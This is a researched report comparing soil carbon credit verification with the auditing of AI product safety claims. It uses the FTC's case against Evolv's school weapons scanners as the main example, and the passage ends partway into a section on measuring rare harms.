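# Soil carbon credit verification as a model for auditing AI safety claims

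## What is a soil carbon credit, and what must be proved before one is issued?

A soil carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a change in farming has drawn from the air into the soil, or has kept in soil that would otherwise have lost it. Some credits cover an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, such as nitrous oxide from fertiliser. Farmers earn the credits, and companies buy them, mostly to offset their own emissions. The carbon stays in the field, and the buyer owns an entry in a database. That entry has value only if the tonne is real and would not have been stored anyway. The organisations that issue credits therefore publish rulebooks, called protocols, which set out how each type of project must measure and calculate its gains.

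### How farming changes soil carbon

Plants take carbon dioxide from the air and build the carbon into roots, stems and leaves. When the plants die, microbes break them down and release most of that carbon, but some stays in the ground as soil organic carbon. Scientists measure this stock in tonnes of carbon per hectare, down to a stated depth. *Agricultural Soil Carbon Credits* (2021), a review by the US environmental group Environmental Defense Fund and the Woodwell Climate Research Center, reports that the top 30 centimetres of the world's agricultural soils hold about 263 billion tonnes of organic carbon and have lost about 31 billion to human land use over the last 12,000 years.

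Regenerative farming practices aim to return some of the lost carbon to the soil. Cover crops are plants, such as clover or rye, that a farmer grows between harvests and does not sell. They give the field living roots and more plant matter to decay for more of the year. Reduced tillage means ploughing less or not at all. Ploughing breaks up the soil and exposes its carbon to microbes. Ranchers usually change how their animals graze, moving the herd from one paddock to the next so that the grass has time to recover.

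Researchers disagree about how much carbon these practices store. The Environmental Defense Fund's reviewers found no scientific consensus that the amounts are large enough to matter much for the climate, and they cite field data in which soils under improved management kept losing carbon, but more slowly than before. Oldfield and colleagues (2024) report that some researchers want stronger evidence before anyone claims a climate benefit from farm soils, while others think the climate crisis is urgent enough to justify learning by doing.

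### The life of a credit

Most projects involve five parties. The farmer changes how they work the land. A project developer signs up farmers, often hundreds of them, collects their records and does the calculations. A registry, such as the non-profits Verra and the Climate Action Reserve, approves protocols, registers projects and issues credits. A verifier, an outside firm that the developer usually pays, checks the claim against the protocol. A buyer purchases the credits.

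*Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets* (Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik, 2026) describes the cycle that most crediting programmes follow. A cover-cropping farm would go through it roughly as follows. The farmer signs a contract, and the developer records how the farmer has worked each field in past years, because that history helps determine what would have happened without the project. The developer submits a project plan. An outside body validates the plan by checking that it fits the protocol, and the registry then registers the project. The farmer grows cover crops for one or more seasons. The developer estimates the carbon gain by sampling the soil, running a computer model or both, and writes a report, which the verifier checks. If the report passes, the registry issues credits into the developer's account. People in the trade call this work measurement, reporting and verification, or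 MRV.

Buyers can purchase credits after issuance, but many sign contracts before the credits exist. A buyer who wants to claim the tonne must also "retire" the credit, which permanently removes it from circulation so that two companies cannot count the same tonne.

Recent issuances vary widely in size. In the United States, the developer Groundwork BioAg received 19,568 credits after SCS Global Services verified its project under VM0042, Verra's protocol for farmland, according to *Groundwork BioAg Issues First Verra Verified Soil Carbon Credits in U.S. Milestone*. A single grazing family in the Australian state of Victoria earned 18,864, according to Beef Central's *Victorian property receives a large issuance of 18,000 soil carbon credits* (2026). Verra (2026) approved 3.03 million credits, the largest soil issuance to date, for a project that the developer Boomitra runs with 158 ranchers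 on about 4 million acres of northern Mexico.

*Farmers receive €1.46m from verified soil carbon credit sales* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the developer eAgronom sold 29,000 Verra credits on behalf of 150 farmers in Poland and the Baltic states, who had changed their practices on just over 28,000 hectares. That comes to about one credit per hectare and €50 per credit.

Estimates of the size of the soil carbon market differ widely. Sylvera, a firm that rates carbon credits, reports in its *Q1 2026 Carbon Data Snapshot* (2026) that essentially no regenerative agriculture credits were issued through 2024, 3.0 million were issued in 2025, and the pace in early 2026 was more than 5 million a year. CCarbon's *Soil Carbon Removal* (2026) reports far more, with 51.31 million soil credits issued and 37.86 million retired. The figures differ partly because CCarbon reports a running total for all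 years. CCarbon also seems to use a broader category, since Sylvera counts almost no credits before 2025. Soil is a small part of the carbon credit market on either count. Sylvera's *Carbon Market Data Snapshot Q2 2026* (2026) reports that 96.8 million credits of all types were issued in the first half of 2026, so at the pace Sylvera reports, regenerative agriculture supplies about one new credit in forty.

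Soil credits still have few buyers, but demand is growing. A report by the data firm AlliedOffsets identified 128 buyers in 2026, up from 80 in 2022 (summarised in Bush, 2026). One of them, Microsoft, signed a 12-year agreement in January 2026 for 2.85 million credits from the US developer Indigo.

### What the developer has to show

Everything else that must be proved depends on the baseline, an estimate of how the field's soil carbon would have changed without the project. Nobody can observe this outcome, because a field can't be farmed in two ways at once, so developers infer it from comparison fields, the farm's own history or a model.

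Additionality means that the carbon gain would not have happened without the project or, in practice, without the money from selling credits. A farmer who is already required by law to plant cover crops, or who makes a profit from ploughing less, would have stored the carbon anyway. Paying that farmer may be fair, but it does not change the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

Permanence is how long the gain lasts. Drought, fire or ploughing by a new tenant can release the carbon back into the air, which is called a reversal. Registries therefore withhold some credits from sale in a buffer pool and draw on them when a project loses carbon.

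Leakage is an increase in emissions that a project causes outside its boundary. If a field yields less grain under the new practice, someone else may clear land to grow the difference. A rancher who rests a pasture may move the cattle to another one.

These conditions matter because buyers use credits to offset their own emissions. Suppose a company emits an extra tonne and retires a credit to cover it. If the credit represents a real and lasting tonne of storage, the storage offsets the emission. If the farmer would have stored that tonne anyway, the atmosphere ends up with one more tonne than if the company had cut its own emissions instead of using a credit.

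### The arithmetic

In simplified form, the calculation for one hectare is:

$$\text{credits} = (\text{project change} - \text{baseline change}) \times \frac{44}{12} - \text{deductions}$$

The two changes are measured in tonnes of soil carbon. The fraction converts carbon to carbon dioxide. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule has a mass of 44, so each tonne of soil carbon corresponds to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The deductions cover leakage, uncertainty in the estimate, and the buffer pool.

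In an invented example, a field in the project gains 0.5 tonnes of carbon per hectare in a year. A similar field nearby, outside the project, gains 0.3 tonnes that year, perhaps because the weather was good or because farmers in the area were already ploughing less. The project can take credit for the difference, 0.2 tonnes. The protocol then deducts 10% for leakage, 15% of what remains for uncertainty, and 20% of what remains after that for the buffer.

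| Step | Calculation | Tonnes of CO₂ per hectare per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gain on the project field | 0.5 × 44/12 | 1.83 |
| Additional gain only | (0.5 − 0.3) × 44/12 | 0.73 |
| After leakage | 0.73 × 0.90 | 0.66 |
| After uncertainty | 0.66 × 0.85 | 0.56 |
| After the buffer pool | 0.56 × 0.80 | 0.45 |

The developer can sell 0.45 tonnes, and another 0.11 goes into the buffer. Counting the whole gain would have given 1.83 tonnes, about four times what the developer can sell.

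Most of that drop comes from the baseline. Subtracting the neighbouring field's gain removes 1.10 tonnes, while the three deductions together remove 0.28. If the neighbouring field had gained 0.4 tonnes of carbon instead of 0.3, the saleable amount would halve to 0.22. If the developer had assumed that the neighbouring field gained nothing, the saleable amount would rise to 1.12, and everything above 0.45 would be over-crediting, which means issuing more credits than the real gain supports. A developer who wanted more credits would therefore gain much more by disputing the baseline than by disputing the size of the buffer.

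Under the formula, a developer can also earn credits for a field that loses carbon, as long as the comparison field loses more. If the project field loses 0.1 tonnes and the comparison field loses 0.3, the difference is still 0.2, so the developer earns the same credits. This is legitimate, since a slower loss does keep carbon dioxide out of the air. But a buyer who wanted carbon taken out of the atmosphere has bought avoided emissions instead, and may not find out. Zelikova, Chay and colleagues (2021) reviewed 14 protocols for the US non-profit CarbonPlan in *A buyer's guide to soil carbon offsets* and found none that tracked removals and avoided emissions separately.

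Most protocols also adjust the formula for nitrous oxide and methane, because a practice that builds soil carbon can raise emissions of these gases. The Environmental Defense Fund found two exceptions among the protocols it reviewed. One, from the marketplace Nori, assumed that projects would cause no net increase in a farm's total emissions.

### How far the rulebooks differ

Two protocols can apply the same formula to the same field and issue different numbers of credits. Emily Oldfield and colleagues made this case in *Science* in 2022, after the Environmental Defense Fund and Woodwell Climate had compared 12 published protocols, most of them from the United States. Woodwell's *A regional approach is essential for high-quality soil carbon credits* says they found "widely disparate approaches" to measurement, reporting and verification. Oldfield says there that the market cannot know whether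 it is reducing emissions unless "one ton of carbon equals one ton of carbon" under every protocol.

Protocols differ widely in their additionality rules. Several exclude practices that are already common in the area, on the reasoning that farmers do not need paying for what most of their neighbours do unpaid. The Climate Action Reserve excluded a practice once it covered more than 50% of the land, Verra at 20%, and Gold Standard, another registry, at 5%. In a county where farmers already plant cover crops on 30% of the cropland, a new cover-cropping project would pass the first test and fail the other two.

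Permanence commitments ranged from 10 to 100 years, depending on the protocol. Australia's government scheme let projects choose either 25 or 100 years, with a 20% cut in credits for the shorter term. Protocols agreed more on leakage, and most required a project to show that its yields had not fallen more than 5% below the baseline.

Zelikova and colleagues at CarbonPlan scored 14 protocols from 1 to 3 on rigour, additionality, durability and safeguards for landowners and communities, then gave each an overall rating from 1 to 5. They concluded that buyers could not rely on any of the protocols to ensure additionality. Ten allowed farmers to have adopted the practice 5 to 10 years before the project registered. Under the Climate Action Reserve's 50% cut-off, a practice too common to qualify alone could still earn credits when combined with a rarer one. Only 3 of the 14 protocols issued credits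 based directly on soil samples. Buffer contributions ranged from 5% to 20%, with no clear relation to the length of the commitment. A 10-year commitment and a 100-year commitment could both carry a 10% buffer.

The two reviews came out in the same year but contradict each other on at least one basic fact, the permanence period of VM0042. The Environmental Defense Fund listed it among the protocols with a 100-year period. Zelikova and colleagues put it between 8 and 40 years, along with every other protocol in their sample except the Climate Action Reserve's, which came close to 100. If two teams of specialists can read the same protocol and differ by at least 60 years, an ordinary buyer has little chance of knowing how long the carbon is supposed to stay stored.

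The CarbonPlan grades should be read with some caution because they apply to rules, and a careful developer can do better than the rules require. Microsoft, a large buyer of soil credits, paid for the work, though CarbonPlan's *Soil carbon protocols* (2021) states that the company had no control over it. The grades also date from 2021, and the rules have changed since. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits, has now approved both the Climate Action Reserve's soil protocol and version 2.2 of VM0042. But credits can still be issued under older rules. Boomitra's record issuance in 2026 was made under version 1.0 of VM0042, the edition that both reviews examined, and Boomitra has promised to move to the newer one.

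### The question for AI products

Companies that sell AI products also make claims about a difference nobody can observe directly. A vendor that says its product makes people safer is comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the product. The improvement might have happened anyway. It may fade after the next update, or the harm may turn up somewhere the vendor does not look. Few published works directly address whether the tests a soil project must pass before it sells a credit can also check an AI safety claim, so the answer has to come mostly from reasoning by analogy. The failures of the soil schemes are as useful to that reasoning as their rules.

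## What do AI vendors claim when they say a product makes people safer?

A safety-benefit claim is a vendor's statement that an AI product reduces harm. There are three kinds, and an auditor needs different evidence for each because not all of them are structured like a carbon credit.

### Outcome, improvement and control claims

A vendor makes an outcome claim when it says that fewer people come to harm with its product than with whatever it replaces. Waymo does this when it compares the crash rate of its driverless taxis with that of human drivers. To check such a claim, an auditor needs a count of the people harmed while the product was in use and a baseline, which is an estimate of how many would have been harmed without it. The best source for that estimate is usually a holdout group, a set of users or sites that the vendor picks at random and leaves without the product.

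An improvement claim is that a new version does less harm than the last one. For example, OpenAI has published figures on how much less often a newer ChatGPT model mishandles conversations with users in mental distress. This comparison is easier to make because the auditor can run both versions on the same test cases. But it doesn't show how people would fare without the product. Suppose an old model gave 20 harmful replies in 1,000 such conversations and the new one gives 5. The vendor can truthfully report a 75% reduction. If the same people would otherwise have talked to a friend or a helpline and received 2 harmful replies, the product still leaves them worse off. A soil carbon developer would be doing much the same by showing that this year's cover crop stored more carbon than last year's, without estimating how much the field would have stored with no cover crop.

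A control claim is a claim that a safeguard exists and works to a stated level, such as "Our scanner detects every gun." The auditor checks that customers have the safeguard switched on, then tests how often it misses what it should catch and how often it stops what it should let through. These checks don't require a baseline. The closest equivalent in a soil project is proof that the farmer planted the cover crop, which a developer needs but cannot sell. A scanner can work exactly as described and prevent nothing if nobody was going to bring a gun, and one that misses some guns may still prevent some harm.

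Only the outcome claim has the same form as a carbon credit. Marketing mixes the three claims, and a vendor can test a control and then advertise an outcome. The best-documented case involves a company that sells weapons scanners to schools.

### What Evolv told its customers

Evolv Technologies, based in Massachusetts, makes a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes how the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. Its selling point was that visitors could walk through without emptying their pockets. According to a complaint against the company by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states by late 2024, and schools made up half of Evolv's business.

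Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, said in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", the BBC reported. The company promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage. The FTC alleged that Evolv also advertised Express as faster and more accurate than metal detectors, with fewer false alarms and 70% lower labour costs.

The claim that the product detects all weapons is a control claim with the level set at 100%. The comparisons with metal detectors cover detections, alarms and wages, but not injuries to students. They look more like outcome claims only because they name what the product replaces.

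### What the tests and the schools found

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner did fairly well and withheld a 52-page one. The security research firm IPVM obtained the longer report in 2022, after someone released it by mistake in response to a public records request. In that version, Express caught most guns but missed two very small handguns and detected only 58% of knives.

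The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* appears to report the same result in terms of misses. The scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs, or 10 misses. The test is too small to estimate the miss rate precisely. If the walk-throughs were independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. But even a test this small refutes a claim to detect all weapons, because a single miss is enough to do so.

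In March 2022 the school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools for $3.7 million. On 31 October a student at one of them, Proctor High School, stabbed an 18-year-old in the head, neck, back and hand with a knife that the FTC said was seven inches long and the BBC said was more than nine. The attacker had walked through the scanners, according to a source at the school who had seen the footage. The district's investigation concluded that the system "was not designed to detect knives". Staff in other Utica schools later found three more knives on students, each time because somebody had reported it. The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with metal detectors but kept them in the other 12 schools because, the superintendent said, it could not afford to get rid of them. The victim sued Evolv, accusing it of misrepresenting its technology, according to Louisville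 Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS' new weapons detectors* (2023).

After the stabbing, school officials turned up the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of all harmless visitors set it off, a school with 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 of them every morning. In 2023 Evolv added a setting meant to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. The company also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC said in its complaint that this made Express more like an ordinary metal detector, which costs less.

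An auditor has to measure "detects weapons" and "ignores harmless items" together, at the setting the school actually uses, because a scanner can do well on either one if its owner gives up the other. NBC Chicago obtained data from the school district in Rockford, Illinois, showing that the scanners found five knives but also repeatedly raised alarms over laptops. Other vendors face the same trade-off. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school switched off CurvePoint's Wi-AI system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

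### The settlement, and what followed

The FTC filed its complaint on 26 November 2024, after a 5–0 vote. One count concerned the claims about what the scanner could do, and the other concerned the NCS4 report, which Evolv had advertised as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, based on more than 1,000 pages of documents, goes further and says that Evolv paid for the testing and set the evaluation criteria.

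A federal court entered the agreed order on 5 December 2024. Its text, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about weapons detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it has sound evidence for them. NBC Chicago's list of the barred subjects leaves out that condition, which makes the order look like a complete ban on such claims. Evolv also had to let schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, unless they had first run a pilot of 30 days or more, bought 15 or more units, or added units after more than 45 days of use.

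Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling had stopped the FTC from recovering money under the part of the law it used here. The commissioners also disagreed about giving schools the right to cancel. Melissa Holyoak objected that it rewrote existing contracts, which she thought went beyond an injunction. Ferguson thought it lawful, though on "the very edge" of the agency's authority. Schools that cancelled owed no further fees, but the order gave them no refund for the years they had already paid for.

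Evolv responded that the inquiry concerned old marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. This is self-serving but partly fair. The FTC's case was about what Evolv had said and what evidence it held. The Columbus test counted missed objects, and the school stabbings are single cases. None of this shows whether schools with Express had more or fewer injuries than they would have had with metal detectors or no screening.

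Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of its 65 eligible school customers kept their contracts, and that the five cancellations covered 24 scanners. The company presented this as proof of the product's value. This is some evidence that customers were satisfied, but a district may also keep a scanner because replacing it is expensive, as Utica did. Rachel Greenstadt, a professor quoted in NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*, calls the gains real but adds that "there's still a big gap between the promises and the reality".

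Evolv has kept growing, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) reports that an Evolv system detected a gun at a high school in McKinney, Texas, in November, and that a student faces charges. The system succeeded in that case, but one detection doesn't show how many guns it missed.

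Investors have done better than the schools. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that Evolv agreed to pay $15 million, about 9% of the estimated maximum damages, to shareholders who said it had misled them about its product, testing and accounting. The court gave preliminary approval in April 2026 and set a final hearing for 24 September, according to Kessler Topaz's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*.

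### The duty to hold evidence first

The FTC did not need to prove that the scanners made nobody safer. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and since the 1970s the agency has read it to require advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A claim is objective if evidence could show it to be true or false. The evidence required depends on the claim, and the FTC expects more when a false claim could get someone hurt. A company that advertises first and tests afterwards has broken the rule even if the tests come out well. Inside Global Tech accordingly describes the case against Evolv as one about "false or unsupported claims".

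The order now requires Evolv to have "Competent and Reliable Evidence" for a claim when it makes it. This means tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise, which qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively and which the profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also support the claim when considered with all other relevant evidence, so Evolv cannot rely on its 25-page report and ignore any relevant evidence in its 52-page one.

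The case followed Operation AI Comply, five actions against deceptive AI marketing that the FTC had announced that autumn. The agency kept applying the rule after the administration changed in January 2025 and Ferguson became chairman. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado, too, must now have competent and reliable evidence before it makes such a claim.

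Like a soil protocol, the rule puts the burden of proof on the seller. But a verifier checks a soil project's report before the registry issues any credits, whereas an AI vendor holds its evidence until a regulator asks for it. Utica bought its scanners two years and nine months before the court entered the order.

### Vague claims are safer for the vendor

Vendors must hold evidence only for objective claims. US law largely permits vague praise, on the theory that no sensible buyer relies on it, so a vendor in trouble can easily switch to vaguer wording. The BBC found that after the Utica stabbing, Evolv changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage to "Safe Zones" and later to "Safer Zones". By March 2025 it described its products as "designed to help create safer experiences". Each revision made the claim harder to refute and less useful to a school deciding what to buy. The FTC could still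 challenge such wording, because its order covers implied as well as express claims, but it would first have to establish what the words mean.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assessment, in which outsiders measure something about a system, from verification, in which they confirm a specific claim by the company. It finds that outside work on these models is mostly assessment, partly because companies have not made claims specific enough to verify. Claims about how well safeguards work are "often vague", and company safety frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk. The paper does not count how many claims have these problems, and its survey of current practice relies on the authors' experience where published sources are lacking. However, some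 of them work at several of the organisations that test these models, so they are well placed to know what companies offer for checking.

### What a claim must state before anyone can audit it

The soil carbon formula needs a number of hectares, a quantity of carbon, a baseline, and a start and end date, so a developer cannot submit a claim that a project "helps create healthier soil". By analogy, an outcome claim about an AI product needs to specify a population, a harm, a comparison and a period. The right-hand column below is an invented example of what Evolv might have claimed in Utica.

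| Part | Soil credit | Weapons scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The fields in the project | All students at the 13 schools |
| Harm or gain | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Injuries from knives or guns on school grounds |
| Comparison | The same fields without the project | The same schools with metal detectors |
| Period | The seasons since the practice changed | The 2022–23 school year |

Evolv's promise of "Weapons-Free Zones" left all four unspecified, and each gap helped the company. Because the promise named no population, a test at a stadium could help sell scanners to schools, where everyone carries a laptop and a binder. The word "weapons" covered guns, which Express mostly caught, and knives, which it often missed. Elsewhere Evolv compared Express with metal detectors on accuracy, speed and cost, but not on injuries. A scanner may be an improvement on an unguarded door but worse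 than a cheaper metal detector, so a buyer needs to know which comparison a promise of safety is based on.

The period a claim covers matters because the product changes. A result from before Utica turned up the scanner's sensitivity is weak evidence of how it performed afterwards, when it was stopping far more people. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold, because a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor can write such conditions only if the vendor has said which version and settings the claim covers.

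## Can the claimed gain be measured at all?

Even when a vendor states the population, harm, comparison and period of its claim, an auditor may be unable to check it because the gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Soil carbon developers have the same problem. *Carbon Farming* (2026), a survey of the field, describes their task as estimating "small, slow, and spatially heterogeneous changes" on a tight budget. With AI products, the harm is usually rare, so a test of ordinary size may include no cases of it.

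### A small gain in a large, patchy stock

Heuvelink, Collazos Cortes and Genova (2025), in *Sampling theory for estimating soil organic carbon change*, show how much soil carbon can vary across ordinary farmland. They built a detailed carbon map of about 2,058 hectares in the north-east of the Netherlands from real soil maps and some simulated variation, so they knew the true values in advance. The top 30 centimetres held an average of 120.7 tonnes of carbon per hectare, with a standard deviation (how far individual spots typically lie from the average) of 36.1 tonnes.

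They then estimated the total from 50 random spots, as if they didn't know the answer, and repeated this five times. The worst estimate was 11.5% too high, or about 14 tonnes per hectare. Bradford, Eash and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the feasibility of quantifying change in agricultural soil carbon stocks*, treat 3 tonnes per hectare over ten years as an achievable gain that would matter for the climate. At that rate, a gain as large as the error would take about 46 years. A surveyor who got the highest of the five estimates one year and the lowest the next would report a loss of 20 tonnes per hectare on land where nothing had changed.

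Halving the typical error in a soil carbon estimate takes four times as many samples, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. *Soil organic carbon assessment in perennial agriculture* calculates how long it would take to detect a gain at a site in Alnarp, Sweden, planted with the perennial grain Kernza. With ten samples, a gain of 0.3 tonnes per hectare a year would take 51 years to detect, and an optimistic 5 tonnes would take three. Detection is even harder on grazing land. Stanley, Spertus and colleagues (2023) found in *Valid inferences about soil carbon in heterogeneous landscapes* that the patchiness of soil carbon is an especially large source of uncertainty there, and that small samples do not reliably detect the changes people expect.

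### How many samples it takes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether fields with cover crops hold more carbon than similar fields without them. The standard formula for the number of samples needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{2(z_a + z_b)^2 s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between samples and $d$ is the true difference between the groups. The value of $z_a$ depends on how often the auditor will accept a false alarm. It is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The value of $z_b$ depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and is 0.84 for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 10 tonnes per hectare, much less patchy than the Dutch example, and a true difference of 1.5:

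$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 10^2}{1.5^2} \approx 700$$

A project gaining 0.3 tonnes a year more than its neighbours needs five years to build up that difference. Because $d$ is squared, the auditor would need more than 17,000 samples per group after one year, but only about 175 after ten. Annual soil credits therefore cannot be based on annual soil measurements unless someone is willing to pay for that many samples.

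The formula also favors the project by assuming that both groups started with the same amount of carbon. An auditor who can't assume this has to sample both groups at both dates and compare the changes. The uncertainty in all four averages then adds up, so the same statistical power requires about 1,400 samples in each of the four sets, or 5,600 in total instead of 1,400.

Going back to the same spots is a cheap way to reduce sampling error. *Paired resampling to detect field-level soil organic carbon stock change* (von Haden, 2024) simulated two surveys of a Wisconsin field whose carbon had not changed. When the second survey used new random locations, the false changes were typically 2.3 tonnes per hectare. Resampling within 10 metres of the original spots cut this to 0.7. The simulation may overstate the benefit, since its data came from samples more than 25 metres apart and could not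 capture much variation at shorter distances. A farmer who knows where the samplers will return could also cheat by spreading compost there, and von Haden suggests choosing new locations where that is a concern.

Pooling fields also makes gains easier to measure. Bradford and colleagues used dense samples from 45 cropland fields to simulate projects of different sizes. For single fields, the estimates often showed large gains or losses when nothing had changed. With about 30 fields and one sample per 1.2 hectares, around 80% of the estimates of the project's average gain fell within 20% of the true figure. These simulations left out comparison fields, which would require more sampling. Still, a developer may be able to estimate a whole project's gain without being able to tell how much carbon any one field gained or lost.

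### Measuring the same soil twice

A developer can take enough samples and still get the wrong answer. The amount of carbon in a soil layer depends on its carbon concentration and on how much soil it contains. Even (2025), in *Large errors in soil carbon measurements*, stresses that both figures must be reliable because the change in carbon is small relative to the total stock.

Most protocols have let developers sample to a fixed depth, usually 30 centimetres. This gives misleading results when a farming practice changes the soil's density. In *What soil carbon certificates are missing*, Brown (2026) says that reduced tillage makes soil about 2% to 3% denser, so 30 centimetres holds more soil and therefore more carbon. In a field with 60 tonnes of carbon per hectare, a 2.5% increase in density could create an apparent gain of up to 1.5 tonnes per hectare, as large as the true difference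 in the calculation above. Brown cites a CarbonPlan estimate that this error, applied across 142 million hectares of US cropland, would produce about 367 million credits for carbon that nobody had removed. Brown works for Isometric, a registry that sells a protocol without this flaw, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

The usual correction, equivalent soil mass, compares the carbon in the same mass of soil at both dates instead of the same depth. Raffeld, Bradford and colleagues (2024), in *The importance of accounting method and sampling depth*, applied both methods to long-running farm experiments in California and Wisconsin and found that the estimated changes could differ by more than 100%. In one California maize and tomato rotation, where the topsoil had become looser, sampling to a fixed depth showed a loss of 3.53 tonnes per hectare over 19 years, which would have reduced the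 farmer's credits. Equivalent soil mass showed a gain of 0.65 tonnes, small enough to be due to chance.

Raffeld and colleagues also want developers to sample to 60 centimetres. More than half the carbon in the top metre can lie below 30 centimetres, and when a farmer stops ploughing, carbon may build up near the surface while less reaches the soil beneath. Shallow sampling would miss that deeper loss and count only the gain near the surface. Deep samples cost more, though, and carbon varies more at depth, so a developer needs more samples for the same precision.

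### Models or repeated measurement

Most developers use a model instead of sampling the soil repeatedly. In measure-and-model, a developer samples the soil at the start, then estimates the later change in soil carbon by running weather and farming records through a computer simulation of soil chemistry and biology. In measure-and-remeasure, the developer samples again after several years. Chen (2025), in *Research Shows the Economic Feasibility of Large-Scale Carbon Measurement*, attributes the popularity of models to an assumption that direct measurement costs too much at scale.

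In *Measure-and-remeasure as an economically feasible approach to crediting soil organic carbon*, Potash, Bradford and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model of project costs and income to test whether projects can afford to measure soil carbon. In their design, the developer assigns the new practice to fields at random and then measures a random subset. They found that a project with thousands of fields could earn a competitive return in five years while measuring about 10% of them. Oldfield, a co-author, puts the scale at about 1,000 fields in *Measuring soil carbon is economically feasible* (2025), and smaller projects may lose money.

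The result depends on commercial farms gaining as much carbon as research plots, which remeasurement is partly meant to test. If they gain less, there will be fewer credits to pay for the sampling. Still, the work undermines the claim that developers must rely on models. Large-scale remeasurement also happens outside the carbon market. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026) reports that Australian researchers returned in 2022–2025 to 308 farm sites first surveyed in 2009–2012.

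Verra's VM0042 permits both approaches but requires modellers to resample at least every five years. The draft *VM0042 Soil Sampling and Analysis Handbook* for developers (Black, Cuba and colleagues, 2026) describes this check, known as a true-up, in which the developer compares the model's predictions with new samples from the same spots. The check tests whether the model overstates the project's gain relative to the baseline. An equal error in the project and baseline estimates cancels out when the developer subtracts one from the other. In a worked example, the developer must resample 396 spots to give a sound model a 95% chance of passing. A model that fails cannot support further credits until the developer recalibrates it and it passes.

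Black and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the true-up. The developer can measure what happened on the project's fields but not the baseline, which exists only in the model, so data from other sites have to stand in for it.

Isometric goes further and recovers over-issued credits from the buffer pool, and the developer must replace them before it can receive more. It also discounts uncertain results by crediting the 30th percentile of the range of plausible values instead of the best estimate, and it gives no credit if that figure is below zero. Suppose the estimate in the earlier example is exactly 1.5 tonnes. The developer would get credit for about 1.2 tonnes with 700 samples per group, 0.9 tonnes with 175, and nothing with 20. This is more lenient than requiring statistical significance at the 5% level, but it still gives the developer a reason to pay for better data.

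### What the Integrity Council approved

In October 2025, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) approved its first two soil protocols, with conditions listed in *Integrity Council approves first sustainable agriculture methodologies from CAR and Verra*. Projects under the Climate Action Reserve's protocol must make a legally binding commitment of at least 40 years and may not use rotational or intensive grazing. Projects under version 2.2 of Verra's VM0042 may use any of its measurement techniques except digital soil mapping, which the Council had not assessed.

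Digital soil mapping uses a statistical model, trained on soil samples and data such as satellite images, to predict the carbon at every point in a project. It could make monitoring much cheaper. According to ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Sustainable Agriculture* (2025), Verra added the technique too late in the assessment for the Council to finish evaluating it, so its exclusion is not a finding that it fails. For grazing, by contrast, the Council thought the Climate Action Reserve's rules might not deal adequately with uncertainty about the number, type and size of animals.

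Few existing credits benefited from the approvals at first. The Climate Action Reserve's protocol had produced about 1 million credits, and the new version of VM0042 had produced none. Verra (2025) counted around 200 projects listed under earlier versions, which the Council had not assessed. The useful precedent for AI is that the Council approved a protocol for particular methods and excluded a promising new method until somebody had checked it.

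### Rare harms and the rule of three

Counting injuries from ambulance records is easier than measuring soil carbon, which varies across a field. But serious harms are rare, so an auditor who runs 1,000 tests and sees no harm can't tell whether the true rate is zero or just low enough for the tests to miss.

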